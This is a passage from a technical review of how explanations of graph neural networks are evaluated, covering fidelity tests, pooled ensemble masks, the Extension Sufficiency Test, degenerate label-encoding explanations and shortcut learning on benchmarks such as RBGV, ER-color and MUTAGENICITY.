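FID+ = 1 if c(f(G∖Gₛ)) ≠ c(f(G)), and 0 otherwise

Across many graphs, FID− is the share of predictions that change when only the explanation is kept, and FID+ is the share that change when the explanation is removed. A low FID− suggests that the explanation is sufficient, and a high FID+ suggests that it is necessary. Tai and colleagues report FID− under the label "FID". Other versions measure the change in predicted probability, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as 0.40. The same fall counts as zero in the versions defined here, because the predicted class stays the same.

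A self-interpretable network computes f(G) from the graph weighted by its own explanation. To compute f(Gₛ), it computes a new explanation for that weighted graph and applies those weights as well. An edge that scores 0.8 both times has a weight of 0.8 in the first prediction and 0.64 in the second.

A researcher can therefore test an ensemble's combined mask on one of its members in two ways. The first is to give the member the graph weighted by the combined mask, but the member then applies its own mask as well. The second is to replace the member's mask with the combined one. Only the second shows how the member's classifier responds to the combined mask alone.

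### The members, their average or a new network

Suppose again that a graph contains two motifs, A and B. Three of five networks rely on A, two rely on B, and the combined mask selects only A. Each network gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 if its motif is present and 0.05 if it is not.

| Predictor | Probability of "yes", only A kept | Probability of "yes", A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Each network that relies on A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
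| Each network that relies on B | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average of all five | 0.59 | 0.41 |

When we test each network separately, the explanation passes both tests for three networks and fails both for the other two. It passes both for the average, whose prediction stays "yes" when only A remains and changes to "no" without A. If one of the three A networks had relied on B instead, the explanation would fail both tests for the average. The probability version is more informative here because it shows that B matters too. Keeping only A lowers the average's probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.59.

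An explanation that passed both tests for every member would contain evidence that each member uses, but it could also contain much that some members do not use. If the combined mask selected both motifs, all five networks would still output "yes" given only A and B and would change to "no" without them, even though each network uses only half of the explanation. Removing the motifs one at a time would reveal this.

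If people act on the averaged prediction, the averaged predictor is the natural one to test. The mean explanation is guaranteed to describe that predictor only if the attribution method is linear in the model. Learned masks are not, so the match has to be tested.

The third option is to use the combined mask to guide the training of a new network. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses this approach to judge explanations from individual explainers. It trains one network with guidance from the explanations and another without it, then compares them on data that differ systematically from the training data. The network guided by annotated explanations did better than the unguided one on every dataset and every split.

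If a combined mask produced a similar gain, it would mark edges useful for learning the task. The test does not involve the original networks, so it could not show whether they used those edges. The accuracy figures for EE have a milder form of this problem, because Tai and colleagues retrained each classifier before measuring its accuracy.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) makes a similar distinction, formally defining explainability for a classification task and separately for a particular classifier. Training a new network provides evidence about the task, while testing the members or their average provides evidence about classifiers, and the two tests can produce different results for the same mask.

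### Consensus Distillation

Consensus Distillation, another method from the EE group, could also provide a single network to test, since it trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's consensus. On their code page, Tai and colleagues present it partly as a way to fix EE's incompatibility with measures such as FID, which need a single explanation.

Distillation usually transfers predictions. *Scalable Consistency Training for Graph Neural Networks via Self-Ensemble Self-Distillation* (2021) describes the standard procedure, in which a student network minimises

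l = l_sup + α·l_dis.

l_sup is the ordinary loss on the true labels, l_dis measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from those of a trained teacher, and α sets the balance between the two losses. In Consensus Distillation, the teacher is the ensemble, and the student also has to learn which edges the ensemble agrees on.

As of December 2026, Consensus Distillation has no published paper or results. Its code page describes it as a submission to *TPAMI* and as "in progress". The page provides code, trained networks and instructions for measuring SHD and AUC on the four datasets from the EE experiments, but no scores, so it is unknown whether the student's masks are as plausible as the ensemble's or how they perform on FID. The method would save computation when explaining new graphs but not in training, which involves the whole ensemble and then the student.

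A good FID for the student would be evidence about the student, but not about the networks that taught it. In the example with two motifs, the student might learn to score both motifs and output "yes" if either is present. Its mask would resemble the consensus and could pass both tests, although none of the five original networks follows that rule. Researchers could check how closely the student resembles the original networks by comparing predictions on graphs that contain only A or only B.

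The student also learns the ensemble's shared errors, because they are part of the consensus it is trained to reproduce. Low SHD between students could be misleading too. Ten students of the same ensemble have the same target, so their masks should be similar even if a second ensemble would have produced a different consensus. A fair comparison would use students of separately trained ensembles.

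### Graphs unlike the training data

Toluene is a benzene ring with one carbon atom attached. Removing the six ring bonds leaves five isolated carbon atoms and one pair, unlike any molecule in the training data. If a network then predicts "no benzene ring", it may be responding to the missing ring or giving an arbitrary answer to an unfamiliar input. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) and *GInX-Eval* (2023) both warn that such changes in the data can distort fidelity tests.

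Tai and colleagues consider the problem especially severe for FID+. During training, a self-interpretable network's encoder receives many explanations as input, but never the graphs that remain after those explanations are removed.

FID− can also change a lot when the masks stay the same. With a GIN backbone on BA-2MOTIFS, CAL's FID− was 17.6% after self-denoising. Retraining the classifier for ten epochs, with the explainer and encoder frozen, reduced it to 1.5%. The high value must therefore have depended on how the classifier handled the weighted graphs, not on which edges the masks ranked highest.

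Tai and colleagues say that this retraining alleviates CAL's problem, but it does not always. With GraphSAGE on MUTAGENICITY, CAL's FID− was 2.0% originally, 6.0% after self-denoising and 10.9% after the retraining.

The test can diverge widely from other measures. After self-denoising and retraining, SMGNN with GraphSAGE had an AUC of 99.8% and a classification accuracy of 99.9% on BA-2MOTIFS, but its FID− was 33.3%. Because there are only two classes and almost all the original predictions were correct, the network must have misclassified about a third of the graphs when given its own explanations as input. One likely cause is the repeated weighting, which weakens messages even along important edges.

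Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Partial deletion.** *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* proposes measures that delete random subsets of edges instead of all of them at once, so that the altered graphs stay closer to the originals.
- **Statistical correction.** *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation* treats the shift in the data as a hidden factor that distorts the relation between explanation and prediction. It corrects for this with front-door adjustment, a method from causal inference that estimates an effect through an intermediate variable.
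- **More natural graphs.** *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods that embed the explanation in a graph resembling the training data. The added edges may, however, contain evidence of their own for one of the labels.
- **Shuffled features.** *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) keeps every edge and randomly permutes the features of the masked nodes within the graph, averaging the predictions over ten permutations.

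Shuffling would not work on BA-2MOTIFS because all nodes start with the same features, so a permutation changes nothing. In molecules, shuffling can put an oxygen atom where a carbon should be, so it does not remove the shift either. The 2026 paper uses its scores to compare methods under the same test, not to measure directly whether an explanation is correct.

A simple control for an ensemble would be to remove as many random edges as the combined explanation contains. If this changes the members' predictions as often as removing the explanation does, a high FID+ is weak evidence for the explanation.

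### Large masks pass easily

A mask that keeps nearly the whole graph usually preserves the prediction. The table shows results from Tai and colleagues, in per cent, for networks with a GIN backbone on MUTAGENICITY.

| Networks | Mean edge score | AUC | FID− |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 88.66 | 91.7 | 0.37 |
| GAT, self-denoised | 74.17 | 93.1 | 1.22 |
| GSAT | 44.39 | 99.0 | 1.11 |
| SMGNN | 20.50 | 98.1 | 1.72 |
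| SMGNN, self-consistency training | 9.55 | 98.3 | 0.61 |

GAT has the best FID− of the five, although it has the lowest AUC and gives most edges a high score. Self-denoising made GAT's masks smaller and more plausible, but FID− rose. That rise was no larger than the variation between networks, so the comparison with SMGNN is better evidence of the bias. But a low FID− does not always mean that a mask is redundant. After self-consistency training, SMGNN reached an FID− of 0.61% with a mean edge score below 10%.

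When masks are averaged, the mean edge score of the combined mask is exactly the average of the members' mean edge scores. Averaging redundant masks therefore preserves their average total importance but spreads it over more edges. The selected subgraph can still shrink once a researcher applies a threshold.

In the earlier example of a molecule with 30 bonds, each network selects 15: the six ring bonds and nine others at random. A majority vote of five networks would select about 12.6 bonds on average, and their intersection about 6.2. A single network's mask may therefore have a lower FID− than the intersection simply because it keeps more than twice as many bonds. Comparing all explanations at the same number of edges, as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework* does for individual explainers, removes this advantage.

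FID+ has a similar bias. If removal means weighting each edge by 1 minus its score, GAT's masks on MUTAGENICITY would leave an average edge weight of about 0.11. A network could easily change its prediction when edge weights are this low, whether or not the mask ranked the right edges first.

### What faithfulness measures can show

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) showed that most such tests fit one template. Each test specifies the allowed changes to the graph and a measure of the change in output.

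The result of a perturbation test can depend on which changes the test allows. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, allowing different changes can move a score across its entire range. They also compared three kinds of network on Motif2, an artificial dataset in which a motif determines the label. When the test could replace the rest of the graph with part of another one, a method called LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT scored 78. When the test could only delete edges, LECI scored 82 and GSAT scored 84. These differences are about as large as the variation between seeds, so the reversal is weak evidence, but the proof shows that much larger shifts in score are possible.

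Azzolin and colleagues' analysis of necessity explains why an ensemble's mask can include both motifs, A and B, and still pass FID+, which deletes the whole explanation at once. For a network that relies on A, deleting both motifs has the same effect as deleting A alone, so the test does not penalise the unneeded edges. They prove that the random-deletion version has the same weakness, because its chance of deleting a given needed edge does not depend on how many other edges the explanation contains.

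They propose deleting a fixed number of edges, b, from the explanation. Suppose b is 3 and breaking any bond of a benzene ring changes the prediction. If the explanation is exactly the six ring bonds, every deletion breaks the ring. If it also contains nine unneeded bonds, the chance of breaking the ring falls to 82%, and if it is the whole 30-bond molecule, to 50%. They set b in proportion to the average graph size in the dataset, because letting b grow with the explanation would bring back the original problem.

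Enlarging GSAT's explanation on Motif2 from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised the older measure only slightly, from 18 to 21, but lowered the new one from 54 to 34. A measure like the new one would suit pooled masks better, because they can include edges that only some of the models need.

But a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. Azzolin and colleagues study injective networks, which lose no information when they combine messages. In such a network, every edge of the graph affects the output, so the only perfectly sufficient and necessary explanation of the graph's label is the entire graph. Perfectly faithful explanations of five injective networks would therefore agree completely and reveal nothing about any of them. This result applies when any change in the output counts, however small. Smaller explanations can still pass tests that count only changes in the predicted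 class.

Self-interpretable networks can in principle avoid this by using a mask to block the rest of the graph, but in practice their explanations often score poorly. Azzolin and colleagues combine sufficiency and necessity using the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. On this scale from 0 to 100, GSAT scored 61 on Motif2 but only 27 on BBBP, a dataset of real molecules. Azzolin and colleagues also cite work by Christiansen and colleagues in which classifiers appeared more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

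One reason is that soft scores let through some information from unimportant edges. Setting those scores to exactly zero raised the faithfulness of RAGE, another self-interpretable network, from 33 to 46 on BBBP. The same change reduced GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92% to 53%, so it is not a general fix. These results mean the masks that EE averages may already be poor descriptions of the networks that produced them.

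Azzolin and colleagues prove that even if a network always marks exactly the right subgraph, its predictions can change in a new setting unless that subgraph is also strictly sufficient, because the rest of the graph can still influence the classifier. The AUC gains from EE therefore cannot show that its members' predictions would be unaffected by misleading parts of the graph outside the subgraph. Faithfulness tests may not show this either, since Azzolin and colleagues later found that most of them can miss degenerate explanations.

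### Comparing explanations across architectures

Probability-based tests are hard to compare across networks. A fall of 0.2 may change the class for one network and be a minor fluctuation for another. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, propose a framework called AIM that avoids this by counting changes of class. It turns each explanation into a set of nodes and then tests it on random subgraphs:

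1. For sufficiency, keep all the explanation's nodes, include every other node with a probability of one half, and check whether the class stays the same.
2. For necessity, leave out the explanation's nodes, include every other node with a probability of one half, and check whether the class changes.

AIM also measures how much explanations overlap between repeated runs, how stable they are when the graph changes slightly, and how well they match annotations. Proszewska and Siddharth applied it to ordinary GNNs and to networks with interpretable parts, such as graph kernel networks, which compare pieces of the input with small graphs learned in training.

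On BA-2MOTIFS, an ordinary GIN explained post hoc by integrated gradients had an overlap of 0.51 with the annotated nodes. Two networks built for interpretability did about as well, with 0.50 for XGKN, which Proszewska and Siddharth designed, and 0.49 for the earlier GKNN. But the same GIN scored only 0.25 with GNNExplainer, and GKNN only 0.20 with a general-purpose Shapley method, so the comparison is between pairs of networks and explainers. The interpretable networks' explanations also varied considerably between runs, especially on real data.

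Large explanations still have an advantage under AIM. The whole graph has perfect sufficiency because there are no other nodes to remove. Proszewska and Siddharth omit a measure of size, arguing that small explanations can miss important features. They choose one cut-off per experiment to maximise the match with the annotations or, where there are none, the sum of sufficiency and necessity. Maximising this sum could favour large explanations, so readers also need to know how large the explanations are.

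Class-based tests suit ensembles of mixed architectures because every member can receive the same random subgraphs. Suppose motifs A and B have five nodes each and do not overlap, and the combined explanation contains only A. The three networks that rely on A would keep their prediction on every subgraph in the sufficiency test. The two that rely on B would keep theirs only when all five of B's nodes survived, with probability 1/32. The average sufficiency would be 0.61, but five networks that each use the explanation moderately could produce the same average. Reporting the members separately would show that the explanation describes three of them very well and the other two hardly at all.

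## Failure cases: when models agree on a wrong explanation

An explanation can pass a perturbation test even if it has nothing to do with how the network reached its prediction. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* shows this using data with known answers. Shortcuts in the training data cause a different failure, in which the explanation describes the network correctly but the network has learned the wrong rule for the task. Pooling several networks may not correct either failure.

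### Explanations that only encode the answer

Azzolin and colleagues built an artificial dataset called RBGV. Each graph has randomly connected red and blue nodes, plus an isolated green node and an isolated violet node. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red, and negative otherwise. Since the green and violet nodes appear in every graph, they carry no information about the label.

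A self-interpretable network can still classify every graph correctly while marking only these two nodes. The part that produces the mask counts the red and blue nodes, then marks the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier outputs "positive" when it receives the violet node and "negative" when it receives the green one, so the mask encodes the answer. A reader would conclude that the green node made a graph negative, when the network had counted the red and blue nodes.

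The usual training objectives permit this, and some favour it. Azzolin and colleagues define an anchor set as a set of nodes, one per class, that appear in every graph. They assume that the network gives each node either the lowest or the highest possible score and marks at least one node. Under these conditions, marking the anchor node that stands for the correct label achieves the lowest possible expected loss in GSAT, SMGNN and CAL, and also in LRI and GMT-lin, which share GSAT's objective. The proof uses node scores, but the argument also works for edges.

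The proof compares penalties. Consider a graph with 30 red nodes, 20 blue nodes and the two isolated ones. Marking either the green node or all 30 red nodes allows a perfect prediction, so the classification loss is zero either way. SMGNN's size penalty is proportional to the share of nodes marked, which is 1/52 for the green node and 30/52 for the red ones. GSAT's penalty is −log r per marked node, or about 0.36 when r is 0.7, so the total is about 0.36 for the green node and 10.7 for the red ones. No explanation can have a lower penalty than the green node, because at least one node must be marked. CAL has no size penalty, so both explanations can reach a loss of zero.

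A second theorem does not require the same nodes to appear in every graph. Instead, each class has its own group of uninformative subgraphs. If every graph contains a subgraph from its class's group, and none of these subgraphs is larger than the correct explanation, then using them as a code for the class gives a loss no higher than the correct explanation's. In molecules, a few kinds of atom and bond occur almost everywhere, so many small pieces could serve as a code.

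Both theorems show that such solutions exist, but not that training will find them. They also assume that the part of the network that produces the mask can determine the label by itself. In the experiments, every layer added a sum over the whole graph to each node's vector, so even the isolated green node received the counts. An ordinary GIN does not do this, so after two rounds of message passing an edge's score depends only on nearby nodes. A GIN that used a code would probably have to place it near the real evidence, such as on a single bond beside a benzene ring.

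### Why many faithfulness tests miss them

Suppose a network of this kind marks the green node of a negative graph. The explanation passes most of the standard tests:

- **Keeping only the explanation (FID−).** The remaining graph has no red or blue nodes, so blue is not in the majority. The network marks green again and still outputs "negative".
- **Removing the explanation (FID+).** Without the green node, the classifier does not receive its code and becomes maximally uncertain. The green node therefore looks necessary. Azzolin and colleagues argue that tests of necessity are unsuitable here in general, because the classifier really does need the code.
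- **Deleting random edges outside the explanation.** The label depends only on the number of nodes of each colour, so the prediction stays the same.
- **Replacing the rest of the graph.** The version they tested takes the replacement from another graph with the same label, so the majority colour usually stays the same.

They propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) instead. For an explanation R of a graph G, it is

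EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), taken over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G,

where f is the whole network and d measures the difference between two outputs. The number of possible subgraphs G′ is usually far too large to check them all, so the practical version samples them:

1. Keep the explanation's nodes and each other node with a probability of one half.
2. Among the edges that remain, keep the explanation's edges and each other edge with a probability of one half.
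3. Run the network on the result, and repeat with new random choices, 50 times in the experiments.
4. Reject the explanation if any of these graphs changes the predicted class or makes the network highly uncertain.

EST samples subgraphs much as AIM's sufficiency test does, but it uses the worst result instead of the average. If only a rare subgraph shows that the explanation is insufficient, averaging therefore doesn't hide that failure.

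EST works on RBGV because removing nodes at random can change the majority. Suppose a graph has 27 blue nodes and 23 red ones, and the network marks the violet nodes as its explanation. Blue loses its majority in 34% of samples, so 50 samples are almost certain to show that the explanation is wrong. With 35 blue nodes and 15 red ones, blue loses its majority in only 0.33% of samples. The chance of detecting the wrong explanation is then 15% with 50 samples and 96% with 1,000.

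Anyone who controls the training can also make a network produce degenerate explanations on purpose. Azzolin and colleagues tested the metrics on such networks and on networks whose explanations were sufficient, meaning that they contained everything relevant to the label. The table shows the percentage of explanations that each metric rejected for SMGNN networks on RBGV and on MNISTsp, a set of handwritten digits represented as graphs whose nodes are small patches of the image. A good metric rejects most degenerate explanations and few sufficient ones.

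| Test | RBGV, degenerate | RBGV, sufficient | MNISTsp, degenerate | MNISTsp, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (FID−) | 12 | 1 | 88 | 1 |
| Delete random edges outside it | 0 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Replace the rest of the graph | 0 | 76 | 99 | 75 |
| Alter the importance scores | 5 | 14 | 92 | 93 |
| EST | 48 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

Of the five metrics, only EST does reasonably well in all four columns. Replacing the rest of the graph scores very well on degenerate MNISTsp explanations, but it also rejects three quarters of the good ones. Failures also occur on real molecules, as in MUTAGENICITY, where FID+ rejected only 4–5% of the degenerate explanations.

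EST still missed about half of the degenerate explanations on RBGV. For GSAT on the same data, more samples raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%, while the other tests levelled off at about 17% or did not improve. EST can also reject a faithful explanation if the network responds oddly to an unfamiliar subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve an explanation that misleads the user. For ensembles, a more serious problem is that EST cannot detect redundancy. As with FID−, a pooled mask passes more easily when it covers more of the graph than its members' masks.

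### How often training produces them

Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks with their normal objectives, choosing settings that encourage small explanations. Besides GSAT and SMGNN, they used DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the nodes. The theorems do not cover DIR. The fourth dataset, SST2P, consists of short texts labelled by sentiment. Each word is a node, and every graph also has two isolated nodes, one comma and one full stop. The table leaves out two DIR networks that predicted too poorly to analyse. Its last column describes examples from individual runs.

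| Dataset | Network | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Rejected by FID− (%) | What the explanations marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | One red node or one blue node |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | The violet node or one blue node |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | Green and violet, or nothing |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | The digit and some background |
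| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | Background |
| MUTAGENICITY | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | Mostly carbon and nitrogen atoms |
| MUTAGENICITY | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | Mostly carbon and hydrogen atoms |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | The whole graph |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | Punctuation and common words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | Emotional words |

EST rejected about half or more of the explanations in seven of the ten cases. It also rejects explanations that are merely incomplete, so its rejection rate is not the share of degenerate explanations. For example, GSAT's explanations on RBGV mark only one red node. That node is relevant to the label, but marking it alone hides that the network had to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes.

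In the clearest degenerate cases, networks marked green and violet nodes, image background or punctuation. In one SMGNN run on RBGV, the network marked green and violet nodes in negative graphs and nothing in positive ones. EST rejected 99% of the explanations for the negative graphs, and FID− rejected none.

These rates depend on the settings. For DIR on RBGV, the researchers cut the share of nodes the network may keep from 50% to 1%, and for SMGNN on MNISTsp they raised the weight of the size penalty from 0.01 to 1. They used GSAT's usual settings throughout, and its rejection rates ranged from 0% to 64.5%. A weak penalty can let a network keep redundant edges, as the experiments with EE showed, but a strong one rewards it for replacing the evidence with a shorter code. Choosing the penalty that gives the smallest or most consistent masks could therefore encourage this replacement.

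Networks trained on real molecules do not always produce degenerate explanations. Tai and colleagues' SMGNN networks, which used a different backbone and other settings, gave explanations that matched the annotated bonds on MUTAGENICITY almost perfectly. But matching the annotations does not make an explanation faithful. In another experiment by Azzolin and colleagues, the explanations marked the digit but left out coloured patches that the networks also relied on heavily.

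### What pooling would do to a code

Azzolin and colleagues did not test ensembles, and no published study appears to have measured how averaging affects degenerate explanations. The claims below are inferences from the results for single networks.

The two colours in the RBGV code are interchangeable, so one network can mark green for "negative" and violet for "positive" while another does the reverse with the same loss. If each of five networks settled on one of the two codes at random, all five would use the same code only one time in 16. Comparing them would usually reveal disagreement, but only about whether to mark green or violet. All five would give every red and blue node a score of zero, so the mean scores for those nodes would also be zero. A majority vote would always select one of the two isolated nodes.

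The disagreement would also look small. Two networks with opposite codes differ on two nodes, and two with the same code differ on none, so the average difference is one node in a graph of 52. If each network instead marked one of the 30 red nodes at random, its explanation would contain at least part of the evidence, but two such networks would differ on 1.93 nodes on average. The networks with the useless explanations would therefore appear more consistent.

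Pooling is more likely to expose the problem when a graph has many uninformative pieces that the networks could mark. On MNISTsp, the AUC of SMGNN's explanations averaged 43.2%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points across runs. The runs therefore did not all make the same mistake, and comparing their masks could have revealed the problem. If five networks each marked a different patch of background, each patch would have a mean score of 0.2, but the digit's score would still be zero.

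Re-explanation would catch only some of these cases. In the RBGV example, a network that receives only the green node marks green again, so self-denoising would not change that node's score. If the network receives only the violet node, it finds no blue majority and switches to the code for "negative", so the violet node's score changes. It is safer to run EST on each network with its own explanation before combining the masks. With 50 altered graphs per explanation, five networks require 250 additional runs for each graph.

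### Shortcuts that every backbone can learn

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but does not determine it, like the carbon rings in Sui and colleagues' example. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026), Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues planted a shortcut in a dataset called ER-color.

ER-color has 1,000 random graphs, each with 50 nodes in five colours and one of two attached motifs, which determines the label. Every training graph also has an extra node, purple for one label and cyan for the other, which the test graphs lack. The researchers made the extra node very easy to learn by making its colour signal 100 times as strong as the others. They trained four backbones with five seeds each. In a second experiment, they marked the nodes that mattered and penalised the networks for responding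 to the rest. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. Guessing would give 50%.

| Backbone | Ordinary training | Training with corrected explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 (11.4) | 71.2 (20.7) |
| GIN | 52.9 (4.2) | 74.2 (21.2) |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 (14.2) | 70.5 (17.8) |
| GAT | 50.9 (4.2) | 74.3 (18.7) |

After ordinary training, all four backbones did little better than guessing once the extra nodes were removed, so they must have relied mainly on the shortcut. A faithful mask for a graph like those in the training data would therefore mark the purple or cyan node, regardless of the backbone. An ensemble of all four would probably agree on that node, although Younesian and colleagues did not test this. Mixing backbones reduces error only if their biases differ, and here all four learned the same bias from the training data.

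The planted signal was unusually strong, and the researchers deliberately trained the networks long enough to learn the shortcut. The result shows that different architectures can learn the same shortcut, but it doesn't measure how often they do so on real data.

The shortcut is less extreme in the Spurious-Motif benchmark, where each of the three motifs tends to appear with a matching base in training but not in testing. Cai and colleagues compared GSAT on two backbones, GIN and LE, and included published results for DIR. The columns show how often the base matched the motif in training.

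| Network | Accuracy at 50% (%) | Accuracy at 90% (%) | AUC at 50% (%) | AUC at 90% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT with GIN | 52.7 | 44.2 | 78.5 | 72.0 |
| GSAT with LE | 42.6 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 72.3 |
| DIR | 45.5 | 39.9 | 78.2 | 49.1 |

With the stronger shortcut, accuracy fell towards the 33% expected from guessing, and the masks matched the motif less well. DIR's masks did no better than chance. GSAT's masks held up better than its predictions. With GIN, they ranked motif edges above other edges in 72% of comparisons (an AUC of 0.72), although the network misclassified more than half of the graphs. A researcher who saw only the AUC would probably overestimate how well the networks had learned the task.

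Different architectures can also share a shortcut on real graphs. In a citation network, the nodes are scientific papers and each label is a paper's subject. Rathee and colleagues chose papers that the models had misclassified, gave each one ten false links to training papers that shared its correct label, and retrained the models. On the Cora dataset, this corrected the prediction for 79 of 88 papers with a GCN, 85 of 86 with a GAT, 6 of 6 with a GIN and 70 of 73 with APPNP, a model that spreads its predictions along the links.

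GNNExplainer then found most of the false links. Its 20 highest-scoring nodes included, on average, 84% of the planted neighbours for the GCN, 88% for the GAT, 100% for the GIN and 67% for APPNP. These explanations are probably faithful, because the predictions became correct after the researchers added the links. But the links were invented, so they aren't evidence of what a paper is about. Pooling the four explanations would probably have made the false links stand out more.

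EST does not detect shortcuts. If a network relies only on the purple node, its prediction stays the same whichever other nodes EST removes, so the explanation correctly passes. Shifted data can reveal the shortcut, because accuracy falls when the shortcut no longer accompanies the label. But shifted data would not expose the RBGV code, because a network that correctly counts red and blue nodes stays accurate when their numbers change, even if its explanation is misleading.

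The shift has to break the particular shortcut the networks use. Testing on more graphs with purple and cyan nodes would not reveal it. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* compares eight explainers on four kinds of shifted split, which makes it more likely that at least one split breaks a hidden shortcut. A researcher who already suspects a particular feature can change it directly, for example by replacing a purple node with a cyan one and leaving the motif alone. If the predictions change, the networks rely on the colour.

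### A correct minority outvoted

Combining explanations can also remove correct evidence that some of the networks found. Suppose two of five networks rely on the correct motif and three on a shortcut, with the same scores of 0.9 and 0.1 as in the example with two sufficient motifs. The mean score is 0.58 for the shortcut and 0.42 for the motif, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the shortcut. Both groups of networks were right in the earlier example, but the scores are the same, so a reader cannot distinguish the two cases using the masks alone.

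Adding networks makes this worse if most training runs find the shortcut. If each network independently has a 40% chance of finding the motif, a majority of five find it 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time, so a single network would be the better choice.

The edges marked by a correct minority are more likely to rank first when the other networks make different mistakes. If the three wrong networks in the example each marked a different part of the graph, each part would have a mean score of 0.26. The motif would still score 0.42 and rank first, although a threshold of 0.5 would exclude it. Shortcuts are a problem because they lead the wrong networks to mark the same edges.

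The ER-color results suggest that such minorities occur. GraphSAGE's average accuracy after ordinary training was 56.8%, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points. Four networks at 50% and one at 84% would give that average, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points (population formula) or 15.2 points (sample formula). Younesian and colleagues do not report the individual results, so other splits are possible. If this split is right, pooling faithful masks with the same scores of 0.9 and 0.1 as before would give the shortcut a mean score of 0.74 and the motif 0.26. The pooled explanation would still favor the shortcut, even though one network had learned the task.

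Correcting the explanations during training seems to have helped only some of the networks. Average accuracy rose to between 70% and 75%, but the standard deviations were about 20 points, so an ensemble of corrected networks could still include both networks that improved and networks that didn't. The ensemble's overall accuracy wouldn't show which members are accurate, but a researcher could test each one separately on graphs without purple or cyan nodes, then pool only the accurate networks' masks.

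Degenerate explanations can also outvote better ones. In one run of each framework on RBGV, GSAT marked roughly one red node in negative graphs, DIR marked the violet node, and SMGNN marked both green and violet. A majority vote would keep violet and drop red, the only one of these colours that matters to the label. In positive graphs, GSAT and DIR each marked roughly one blue node and SMGNN marked nothing, so blue would win the vote if GSAT and DIR chose the same node.

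Giving more weight to networks that do well on EST would not have solved this. EST rejected 58.7% of GSAT's explanations in that run but only 47% of DIR's, because a single red node is also an incomplete explanation. A more informative test would be to turn red nodes blue until blue is in the majority, leaving the green and violet nodes as they are. The result is still an ordinary RBGV graph, so an accurate network should change its prediction to "positive", which would show that it depends on nodes the vote had dropped.
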